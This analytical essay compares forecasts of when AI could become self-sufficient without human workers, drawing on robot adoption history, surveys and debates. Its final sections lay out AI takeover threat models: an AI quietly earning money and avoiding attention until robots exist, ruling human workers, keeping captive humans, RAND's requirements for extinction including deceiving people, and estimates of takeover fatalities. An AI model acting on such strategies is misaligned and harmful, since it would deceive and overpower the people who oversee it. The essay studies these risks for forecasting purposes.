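New machines have usually spread more slowly than factories could have made them, and Lee bases his forecast largely on that history. He has reported for years on Starship Technologies' delivery robots and Waymo's self-driving cars, both of which worked in demonstrations long before they were common.

### Delivery robots that worked in 2020

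A Starship robot is a cool box on six wheels that carries food along pavements at up to four miles an hour. In the spring of 2020, Lee had one deliver a burger at George Mason University in Virginia. He jumped in front of it twice, and it steered around him both times. The burger arrived warm. In an article republished by Webex as *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future*, he wrote that the technology worked. He thought Starship's fleet could soon grow from hundreds of robots to thousands, and eventually to millions.

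Starship Technologies' fleet of delivery robots doubled about once a year from 2018 to late 2021, and about once every three years after that. It grew from 127 robots in 2018 to just over 1,000 in late 2021 and 2,414 at the end of 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries (Starship Technologies, 2026). The 2018 and 2025 figures are from Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, and the 2021 figure is from The Christian Science Monitor's *Robots roll to the rescue amid surging demand for food delivery*.

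In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he couldn't tell exactly why growth had been so slow, given that the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspected a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. His 2020 article describes some of that labour. Starship had to map each area, sign up shops and get the city's agreement, and its employees picked groceries off the shelves and loaded them into the robots.

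Even moving existing robots to a new business takes work. Starship is leaving American university campuses, where it kept about 1,200 robots, to focus on grocery delivery. "The robots transfer; the operational model does not," its chief executive told Food On Demand in *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations*. Starship says that in Finland, where its grocery business is established, about 800 robots make a fifth of all grocery deliveries.

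Starship is weaker evidence about industrial robots because each delivery saves so little. The company claims its robots save $3 to $4 per delivery compared with a courier, so a robot that made ten deliveries a day would save $30 to $40. Binder's imagined humanoid does about $700 worth of work a day, so businesses would put up with far more trouble to get it.

### Waymo's last fraction of a percent

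Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalls a perfect demonstration ride in a Google car in about 2014. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Lee (2025) recalls in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the news excited him because he already believed large-scale use was close. In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*.

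Most of the delay came from rare situations. Lee says that Waymo's software was handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That improvement means eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and rarer failures take more driving to observe. To record 100 examples of something that happens once every 10,000 miles, a fleet has to drive a million miles.

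Simulation can help with this. Waymo (2026) explains that it simulates traffic that reacts when its software brakes or swerves, because the other cars in a replayed recording don't. This lets Waymo test some rare events before any car meets them on the road.

People disagree about whether better AI would have brought self-driving cars sooner. A Waymo vice president told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that systems relying on a single neural network could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since its long head start is its main advantage over newer rivals. Cotra thinks limited intelligence was the main obstacle. Waymo started before modern deep learning, so it spent some of its 17 years waiting for methods that a robotics company starting today already has. If a newer company such as Wayve reached the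 same safety record in a few years, Waymo's history would be a poor guide to how long humanoid robots will take.

Waymo has grown much faster since its cars became reliable. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). It also beat an earlier plan to expand from 1,500 cars to 3,500 (CBT News, *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*). Growth has since slowed in California, its largest market. Rides there rose 50% in the year to September 2026, after a summer in which Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

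Even so, Waymo is tiny compared with Uber, which provided about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 260 million a week. Waymo would have to double its rides nine times to match that. This would take nine years at one doubling a year, and about 15 years at California's recent pace. Waymo can sometimes start paid rides within months of mapping a city, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that progress is much slower in places without rules for robotaxis.

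### Electric motors, factory robots and "normal technology"

American factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900, and about half by 1920. Early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and could be placed wherever it was most useful. That usually required a new single-storey building, and owners had little reason to pay for one while their old factories were still in good condition.

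Factory robots have spread slowly too. General Motors installed the first one in 1961. By 2023, the International Federation of Robotics counted 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. Binder blames the robots' lack of intelligence. They couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. If he is right, we can't infer much from their slow spread about how quickly robots that can work out their own movements would spread.

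Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, after AI methods improve, developers still have to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to change their jobs, rules and habits to use those products. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but developers discover many of a product's failures only after people start using it. Where failures are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers can expand a product's use only gradually.

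Binder points out that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor measure. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Some workplaces have since started using AI much more. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

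Much of the delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from people learning to work differently. An AI that could run a factory could also redesign it, and its copies could apply the same design elsewhere the next day. But it would still have to run machines to find out how they fail, and wait for concrete to set and permits to arrive. These delays are the strongest part of the case for decades, because extra intelligence does little to shorten them.

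The case for decades is also stronger for self-sufficiency than for automation in general, because self-sufficiency depends on the slowest part of the production stack. Suppose the stack had 50 kinds of site, and each had a 90% chance of being able to run without people within ten years. If those chances were independent, the probability that all 50 could do so would be about 0.5%. They would not be fully independent, since a robot good enough for a copper mine would probably also be useful in a quartz mine. If every site depended only on whether the same general-purpose robot worked, the probability would be 90%. Lee's doubts about humanoids therefore matter more to his forecast than his estimate for any one industry.

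### Solar panels, batteries and bombers

Some technologies have spread much faster. The world had about 1 gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and more than 2,000 gigawatts at the end of 2024, so the total doubled roughly every two years. The price of lithium-ion batteries fell by about 97% in the three decades after Sony began selling them in 1991. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, and by 1944 it was completing about one bomber an hour.

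In each of these cases, factories were making more of something that already worked. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, so engineers had almost half a century to improve it before the boom. Ford was building another company's bomber, which was already flying. Solar panels and batteries are also standard products that buyers can install without reorganising everything else they do. The US government was willing to buy all the bombers Ford could make.

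Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid to 100 million or more. That estimate starts from a similar point to these cases, so they are a fair test of it. If factories began by making 200,000 robots a year, each lasting ten years, and doubled their output every two years, as fast as solar power grew, there would be 100 million working robots after about 15 years. That is in the middle of Lee's range, so Lee isn't assuming that robots would spread unusually slowly. To reach 100 million in ten years, output would have to double about every 15 months, which is faster than solar power grew.

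Robot production could grow faster than the solar industry did, because robots could help build more robots. Wartime factories also grew faster than the solar industry. But neither example covers the years it takes to make a robot work reliably or the time it takes to adapt mines and factories to robots. Waymo's self-driving cars are a better comparison for making robots reliable, and adapting mines and factories is more like electrification.

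Factory owners in 1900 were slow to electrify because their old buildings were still sound. Old buildings might matter less in an economy that was already growing fast. If it quadrupled in size, at least three-quarters of its factories would be new, and their owners could design them for robots from the start. A few old plants could still cause delays if they made something that all the new ones needed.

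### Why Cotra and Binder expect shorter delays

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replies that the AI industry has a culture that favours new technology and is not a heavily regulated business selling to consumers. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and she guesses that chip designers are using AI wherever they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could move into its business. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the stack by the time the final capabilities arrive, so installing the newest ones would be quick. For these reasons she doubts that other obstacles would add more than a couple of years, though she calls this an open research problem.

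This addresses some of the obstacles that slowed Starship and Waymo. A robot inside a chip factory doesn't need to get a city's permission to use the pavement or win over passengers. Her argument is less convincing for mines, ports and power grids, which the AI production stack also needs and governments regulate closely. An AI company that bought a copper mine, for example, would still need permits to expand it.

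Cotra and Lee also start counting at different points. Her estimate of a couple of years starts when AI has the raw capabilities, while his 10 to 20 years start with a working prototype. If a good humanoid robot appeared in 2030, became reliable enough for unsupervised work in 2038, and was in use throughout the AI industry by 2040, Cotra could count a delay of two years and Lee one of ten. They would still disagree about how long robots would take to become reliable, because she expects AI to improve quickly enough to shorten that stage.

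Binder argues more broadly that slow adoption would delay rapid growth but could not prevent it. He compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, who can start work in the existing economy, whereas cars and trains first needed roads and tracks. He accepts that regulation would cause delays, but thinks somebody would always allow the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another state, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't.

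The comparison with skilled labourers holds only if robots can fit into jobs as people do. Starship's robots could not, although a more intelligent robot might. Competition between countries would also speed up growth more than self-sufficiency, because a permissive country could build factories quickly and still import machines or materials from places where people did the work.

Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen. But it doesn't help much in estimating the time between when AI could take control and when it could survive without people, because the delay might make up most of that time.

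### The last few tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and then expand the whole operation, which is compatible with Binder's 20-fold growth. If only people can do a share *f* of the tasks, and everyone moves into those tasks, production can grow by a factor of 1/*f* before it runs short of workers. Automating 95% therefore allows 20-fold growth, and automating 99% allows 100-fold growth.

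The table shows how long that growth would take if output doubled once a year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Possible growth before workers run short | Time this would take |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 years |

In all three cases, production would stop if everyone died, provided the tasks still done by people were essential. Employment would not have fallen, because everyone would have moved into those tasks. Growth figures are therefore a poor way to tell whether AI still depends on people.

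Waymo has already reached a version of this stage. Its cars have no drivers, but in California its remote staff helped them 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles. If each case took two minutes and the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, one hour of remote help would support about 300 hours of driving. The help costs so little that it hardly limits the number of cars. The cars also need depot staff to charge and maintain them, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, so without the remote and depot staff the fleet would stop once its batteries ran down.

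Some of the remaining tasks might exist only because a law or a customer requires a person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to consist of supervising AI. The law may require a supervisor who only approves decisions, but a factory could keep running without one if its machines could skip the approval. The factory would stop, however, without a technician to clear a jam that no robot can reach. Rules that require supervisors would therefore not stop AI from becoming self-sufficient, though rules that keep capable robots out of a workplace could.

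### Who would pay to replace the last worker

The savings from automation shrink as fewer people remain. Suppose a plant has one post that needs someone day and night, and fills it with four people who each cost $60,000 a year. If a machine for that task cost $20 million to develop, a single plant would need 83 years to recover the cost, but 500 plants with the same post could together recover it in two months. Companies would automate common tasks first, and the people who remained would mostly be doing unusual ones.

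A general-purpose robot would change this calculation, because its development cost would be spread over every task it could do. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that if employers could use humanoid robots for a growing share of jobs, automation might reach 100% after a decade or so. If companies kept using specialised machines with human helpers, he would expect people to remain essential.

A shortage of workers would also give companies a reason to automate the remaining tasks. If the economy grew 20-fold and everybody was already busy with the last 5% of tasks, wages for those tasks would soar, making it more profitable to automate them. That is a good reason to agree with Binder that somebody would probably find a way to do so by then. But this incentive depends on the remaining tasks needing many people. If the AI production stack needed just 10,000 people, there would be no general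 shortage. At $60,000 each, they would cost $600 million a year, or 0.06% of the revenue of an industry with sales of $1 trillion. Their employers might have more profitable things to automate.

Others might pay for automation for reasons besides saving on wages. An army might want weapons factories that could keep working while civilians sheltered, and a mining company might want nobody underground. Employers might also worry about strikes. Lifts that passengers could operate themselves existed by about 1900, but many tall buildings in New York still employed operators in 1945. That year the operators went on strike, leaving office workers with only the stairs. Over the following decades, most owners replaced the operators with push-button controls.

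## What forecasters and surveys say about the two dates

Very few people have forecast when AI could survive without humans. Many more have forecast AGI or superintelligence, but most of them considered only work that a person could do at a computer. Their forecasts are much stronger evidence about when AI might become able to outmanoeuvre people than about when it could run physical industries such as mining.

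### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed every human in the first three months of 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. In a debate with Lee, she repeated the ten-year forecast and added that self-sufficiency could very well come sooner.

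Lee said that 20 years is the earliest that self-sufficiency sounds plausible to him. He gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving, with a median of 50 years. That leaves more than 40% for the period between 20 and 50 years from now, and 30% to 40% for later dates. His forecast is therefore very spread out, and quoting only the median makes it sound more certain than it is.

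What happens by 2036 will partly test the two forecasts. If AI is self-sufficient by then, that will favour Cotra's forecast over Lee's by more than five to one, since Cotra gave it over 50% and Lee gave less than 10% for a period twice as long. If it isn't, that will favour Lee's forecast by only about two to one, assuming Cotra's probability is just above 50%. If 2036 falls in the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, people may disagree about whether AI is self-sufficient.

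Cotra's forecast also includes the route through tiny self-copying machines, so slow progress in humanoid robots would count against only part of it. Lee considers that route much less likely, but Cotra finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. They disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology.

Lee thinks an AI directing human labour could in principle run a whole society a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can. Given his median date for such robots, that would be possible within 40 years. He hopes people wouldn't put up with an AI running society this way.

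### Dates for Cotra's six milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra estimated when AI research and AI production would each pass three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. In Planned Obsolescence, she expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years of April 2026, and supremacy within a year of parity.

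| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | No later than mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | By about early 2031 | No earlier than mid-2032 |

The adequacy and supremacy entries for production only set limits on the date of self-sufficiency, because the thresholds come in a fixed order. Self-sufficiency requires somewhat more than adequacy, and Cotra considers supremacy well past self-sufficiency. Her production dates are therefore consistent with her forecast for 2036, and may mean that she expects self-sufficiency a few years before then.

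The date for production parity leaves little time to build robots. Even if demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière's figures imply only about 12 to 22 million humanoids by the end of 2031, compared with the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess about today's stack. Parity doesn't require machines to replace all of those people, and other kinds of machine would do some of the work. But for demand to surge that soon, humanoids would have to become useful enough within little more than a year.

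Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his own dates next to Cotra's. His median is early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for what he calls "AI stack + conflict parity". This second milestone is the point at which it would be better to fire every human than to go back to the AI of 2020, across all the work of maintaining the AI stack and winning wars, including mining, construction, manufacturing, hacking, military strategy and logistics. He requires manufacturing to be fully autonomous, but allows a short period after the humans leave for machines to switch to new jobs.

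Greenblatt may have come closer than any other forecaster to dating both takeover capability and self-sufficiency. But he gives one date for the combination, so his forecast can't show how far apart the two might be. An AI might be able to win a war years before it could run a copper mine without humans, and it would reach his milestone only when it could do both.

### Why subtracting two dates gives too long a gap

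The median dates for research and production are nearly four years apart in Greenblatt's forecast and about two and a half years apart in Cotra's. Greenblatt warns that the difference between two medians is usually longer than the median wait between the two milestones.

Suppose a first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 10 years, and the wait for a second is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6 years. The median time to the first milestone is 4 years, and the median wait is 2. The median of the nine possible totals is 8 years, so subtracting the first milestone's median from the second's gives 4 years, twice the actual median wait. This happens because a long delay in either part makes the total long.

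Greenblatt's forecasts show a similar effect. His median date for parity in AI research is about 3.5 years before his median date for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Yet his median estimate of the wait between the two is about 1.75 years, provided research parity arrives before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that condition, since he expects later steps to go faster if earlier ones come soon. If the wait for production shrank by the same proportion, it would be about two years instead of nearly four.

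His dates also rest mostly on evidence from software. He shortened his forecasts in early 2026 after AI systems completed programming projects that would have taken people months or years. In those projects, the AI could write its own tests and keep correcting the code until it passed. He found AI much weaker at tasks where checking the result was expensive or required good judgement. Finding out whether a new chip process works is expensive, so the programming successes are better evidence about AI research than about AI production.

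Greenblatt calls his guesses unstable and says he moved towards later dates during the week before he published them. They account for ordinary regulation, but mostly not for aggressive government action to slow AI down.

### AGI forecasts that leave out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Someone who held both median expert views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

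This definition leaves out electricians, miners and most people who repair things. Cotra therefore expects machines to master the AI industry's physical and mental work by 2036, about 14 years before the median expert expects them to master mental work in general. Lee's median is about 2076, which would give robots 26 years after the panel's date to catch up on physical work. His forecast therefore looks much less extreme next to the panel's than next to Cotra's.

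The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, focuses on programming. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, had AI programming autonomously in 2027. The group's next forecast moved that to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. That forecast also dropped any date for the destruction of humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, then moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, the group's dates had moved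 slightly earlier again.

A median date doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. His 10% and 90% dates for programming alone are about 57 years apart, a wider gap than the one between Cotra's and Lee's medians for self-sufficiency.

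The AI Futures Project's model of that forecast left out robots building things, AI designing and manufacturing its own hardware, and automation of the wider economy. Lifland used his judgement to allow for these. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder, and he raised this to 60%, partly because automated hardware production might speed up AI progress. His forecast therefore includes physical automation as a factor in how soon AI becomes superintelligent, but gives no separate date for it.

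AGI already exists if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

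People also expect much less of AI when they think about their own jobs. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic, which published the results. They found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Over half of Anthropic staff expected this of their own work, perhaps partly because most people at an AI company work at computers, while many Americans do physical work. US adults may also expect a discovery sooner because people know the awkward parts of their own jobs, and most jobs don't consist of making one discovery.

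### The robots in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a robot economy. It is a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Even in the slower future of "AI 2040", robots do most of the work. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. In one version of Binder's transition model, an economy takes more than six years to double twice after machines become able to do all the work. For the economy in "AI 2040" to be doubling every year by 2035, machines would probably have to be able to do all the work before 2030, unless production methods had improved a great deal.

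The scenario's employment figure doesn't show whether machines could run the economy without humans. Eight per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. They might be doing jobs that nobody needs, or they might include the only people who can service a chip factory.

One reader objected that the build-out depends on several things going right. Investors would have to keep funding it, without a crash that cut spending for years. Shortages of electricity, memory chips and factory equipment would have to ease quickly. Robots would have to become able to build and run power stations, mines and robot factories without needing an unpredictable breakthrough. The plan also seemed circular to the reader, because robots would build the infrastructure for better AI but would need better AI to work.

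The team replied that shortages do slow growth in its scenario, but not enough to prevent those rates. It also argued that progress in robots and in AI research go together, so if AI companies are close to fully automating their research, they are probably also close to having robots that can reliably run mines and chip factories.

Another commenter, who had spent a lot of time in industrial settings, didn't accept that one leads so directly to the other. He gave the example of folding sheet metal, which is extremely hard for a machine to learn even though people think of it as basic. Permits, raw materials and transport would add more years. He expects a robotics company founded now to take until about 2040 to mature.

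The team's argument is a reason to expect robots sooner if AI research is automated sooner, but the two could still arrive ten years apart. The team's reply didn't estimate this delay. Cotra's milestones imply a delay of only about a year and a half, from her limit for supremacy in research to her median for production parity.

### What a model car adds on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Only the second question, the harder of the two, requires a robot, and its median date was four years and two months later.

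The robot has to assemble a detailed model car from its instructions. This is a real test of dexterity, but one successful demonstration would be enough, even if the robot were slow, very expensive and the only one in the world, and even if it broke down the next day.

The other requirements differ too:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, using text, images and audio |
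| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and do well on a school maths exam | Score well on questions in many academic subjects |
| Other skills | Learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge* | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
| Robotics | None | Assemble the model car |

The four-year wait therefore can't be a forecast about robots alone. Current AI models do very well on academic questions and interview-style programming, so the long conversation and the model car probably account for most of the wait. The medians don't show how much each contributes, and subtracting one median from the other probably overstates the wait.

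The gap has also narrowed. Early in the year, *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported medians of February 2028 and July 2033, five years and five months apart. By July, forecasters had moved the easier milestone six months later and the harder one nine months earlier.

### Two survey questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks separately when it will be possible to automate every occupation.

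Researchers answered the newest edition of the survey in December 2024, and it came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for automating every occupation. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The median for automating every occupation was 2116 in the 2023 edition, which had 1,714 respondents according to *Futures of Intelligence*. The gap between the two medians shrank from 69 years in the 2023 edition to 56 in the newest.

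Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. On this reading, the entire 56-year gap between the dates comes from how people understood the questions.

Some of the gap could still reflect what researchers believe about physical work. They might picture reports and computer programs when they read "every task", but plumbers and nurses when they read "every occupation". In that case, many of them do expect physical work to take decades longer. Or they might think of priests and footballers, jobs in which people may always want a human, which would have nothing to do with AI production. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different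 definitions and wording may explain part of it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also attributes the contradiction to how the questions are framed. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as doing most professions at least as well as a typical human. If that were the survey's definition, it would make sense for full automation to come later, because the last few professions could be much harder than the rest. The contradiction is real under the stricter definition that Portfolio gives.

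The gap between the researchers' two answers is larger than the gap of about 40 years between Cotra's date, 2036, and Lee's, 2076. Cotra's date is close to the researchers' answer about tasks, and Lee's is between their two answers. The date can therefore depend more on which question is asked than on who answers it.

Both questions are about when machines could do the work, not when they would be adopted, so the years spent building and installing robots would have to be added.

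The people who answered may not be typical either. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. It analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. According to the review, expert surveys in general may have the opposite problem and attract too many people who are optimistic about AI. Researchers can also publish papers on machine learning without knowing how industrial processes such as copper smelting work.

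### What nobody has asked

No survey, prediction market or forecasting tournament seems to have asked when AI could sustain itself if every human died. The direct forecasts come from two people, one of whom proposed the milestone. Neither has given a date for when AI could take control. Cotra considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but decided this was much more confusing, partly because it's unclear what counts as a takeover.

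Surveys about AI disasters don't show whether researchers expect a takeover before or after AI can run an economy without humans. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The question has no time frame. It also combines disempowerment, which might be possible while AI still needed people, with extinction, which an AI that needed people would not survive.

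The Cybernews survey did include a deadline of five years. According to Playtech, 30.4% of the researchers thought it very plausible that AI able to improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within that time, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. But a major risk could mean many things besides takeover, and the survey's definitions of AGI and superintelligence cover only intellectual work.

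Past mistakes suggest that the gap between the two dates could be longer than forecasters think. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. Predictions about robots have often been too optimistic, including Lee's about delivery robots and Fiat Chrysler's about self-driving minivans. If both patterns continued, AI would become dangerous sooner than people expect and self-sufficient later. But there are few examples involving robots, and Lee has already adjusted for them.

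A better survey would describe specific jobs, such as repairing a lithography machine or clearing a blocked furnace, and ask when robots could do them with nobody there. It would then ask each respondent how long AI would still need humans after it became able to take control, so that readers wouldn't have to estimate that wait by subtracting one median from another.

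## Whether AI could take control while it still needs people

Many people doubt that AI could be dangerous before robots can replace human workers, because an AI would be foolish to attack the people who keep it running. If they are right, anyone who accepts Lee's median date for self-sufficiency can expect about fifty years without an AI takeover. Slow progress in robotics would not give that protection if AI could take control while it still needed people.

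### The argument that AI needs humans

Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Kaj Sotala looked for modern versions of this argument while working on the survey that became Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). In *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that he had often heard people claim AI would preserve humanity because it would always need something humans have, but he had only two sources for this.

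Put together from several forum discussions, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI with goals for the future wants to keep running.
2. It can't keep running without electricity, chips and repairs.
3. Until robots can do the work, only people can supply these.
4. The AI will therefore not attack people until robots can replace them.
5. People are therefore safe from an AI takeover until there is a robot economy.

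In one scenario, the AI would first need its own robotic miners, truck drivers, mechanics and power plant workers. Until then, it would do better to earn money online, pay its own server bills and avoid attention.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave two reasons for machines to keep people, according to a participant in Sotala's thread who had interviewed him. The first was that it is very hard to remove every dependency from a complex system. The second was that people serve as a backup, since they would eventually rebuild the machines if all of them disappeared. The first reason holds as long as some tasks still need people. The second gives an AI a reason to keep some humans alive, but it could do that by holding a few thousand in captivity.

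The second step of the argument is sound. So is the third for now, although an AI might last for a while on stockpiles of chips and fuel. The first step is weaker, because an AI might have only short-term goals, and even one that wanted to survive might misjudge how much it needed people. Competing AI systems might also depend on the same power stations, and any one of them could wreck those stations, just as fishing fleets have often destroyed the fish they depended on.

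The fourth step follows only if "attack" means killing the workers or driving them away. An AI that needed those workers could still give them orders. The fifth step then moves from attack to takeover, which is different. One participant in Sotala's thread pointed out that an AI's need for humans doesn't guarantee a good outcome for them.

### What RAND found about extinction

The argument is strongest against extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, describes a 2025 study he led at the research organisation RAND on whether AI could kill everyone. His team examined whether an AI could succeed using nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, but not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They decided that a nuclear war would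 most likely leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND lists the ability to keep operating without human maintainers as one of four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would also need to have extinction as its objective, gain access to the necessary physical systems, and persuade or deceive people into helping it. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. They also considered it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

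RAND's requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. Vermeer explains that an AI would have to carry on without people because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society began to collapse. That might take years, but it would eventually end, so an AI could in principle do it with stored fuel and spare parts, without being able to make chips. If it cared what happened to it afterwards, though, it would have to be self-sufficient first.

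An AI that cared about its future would have to worry about catastrophes much smaller than human extinction. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Cotra guesses that the AI production stack needs tens of millions of workers, so a collapse would destroy the AI long before it destroyed humanity.

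However, the AI's dependence on people would give it no direct reason to protect those it didn't need. If the stack needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population. If each of them relied on nine others for food, housing and care, the total would be 500 million, or about 6%. In practice, this dependence would protect many more people than that, because the stack is spread across the world and its workers would be unlikely to keep working while everyone around them was dying.

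In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, they would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from machines expanding their industry until people can't live on Earth. That could happen only after machines could build industry on an enormous scale, so his estimate fits the idea that extinction could come only after a robot economy.

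Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody. Sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. But a weaker AI would be less confident of winning, so it would have more reason to kill people who might resist. An AI that still needed human workers would probably be weak in other ways too, so both considerations would apply to it.

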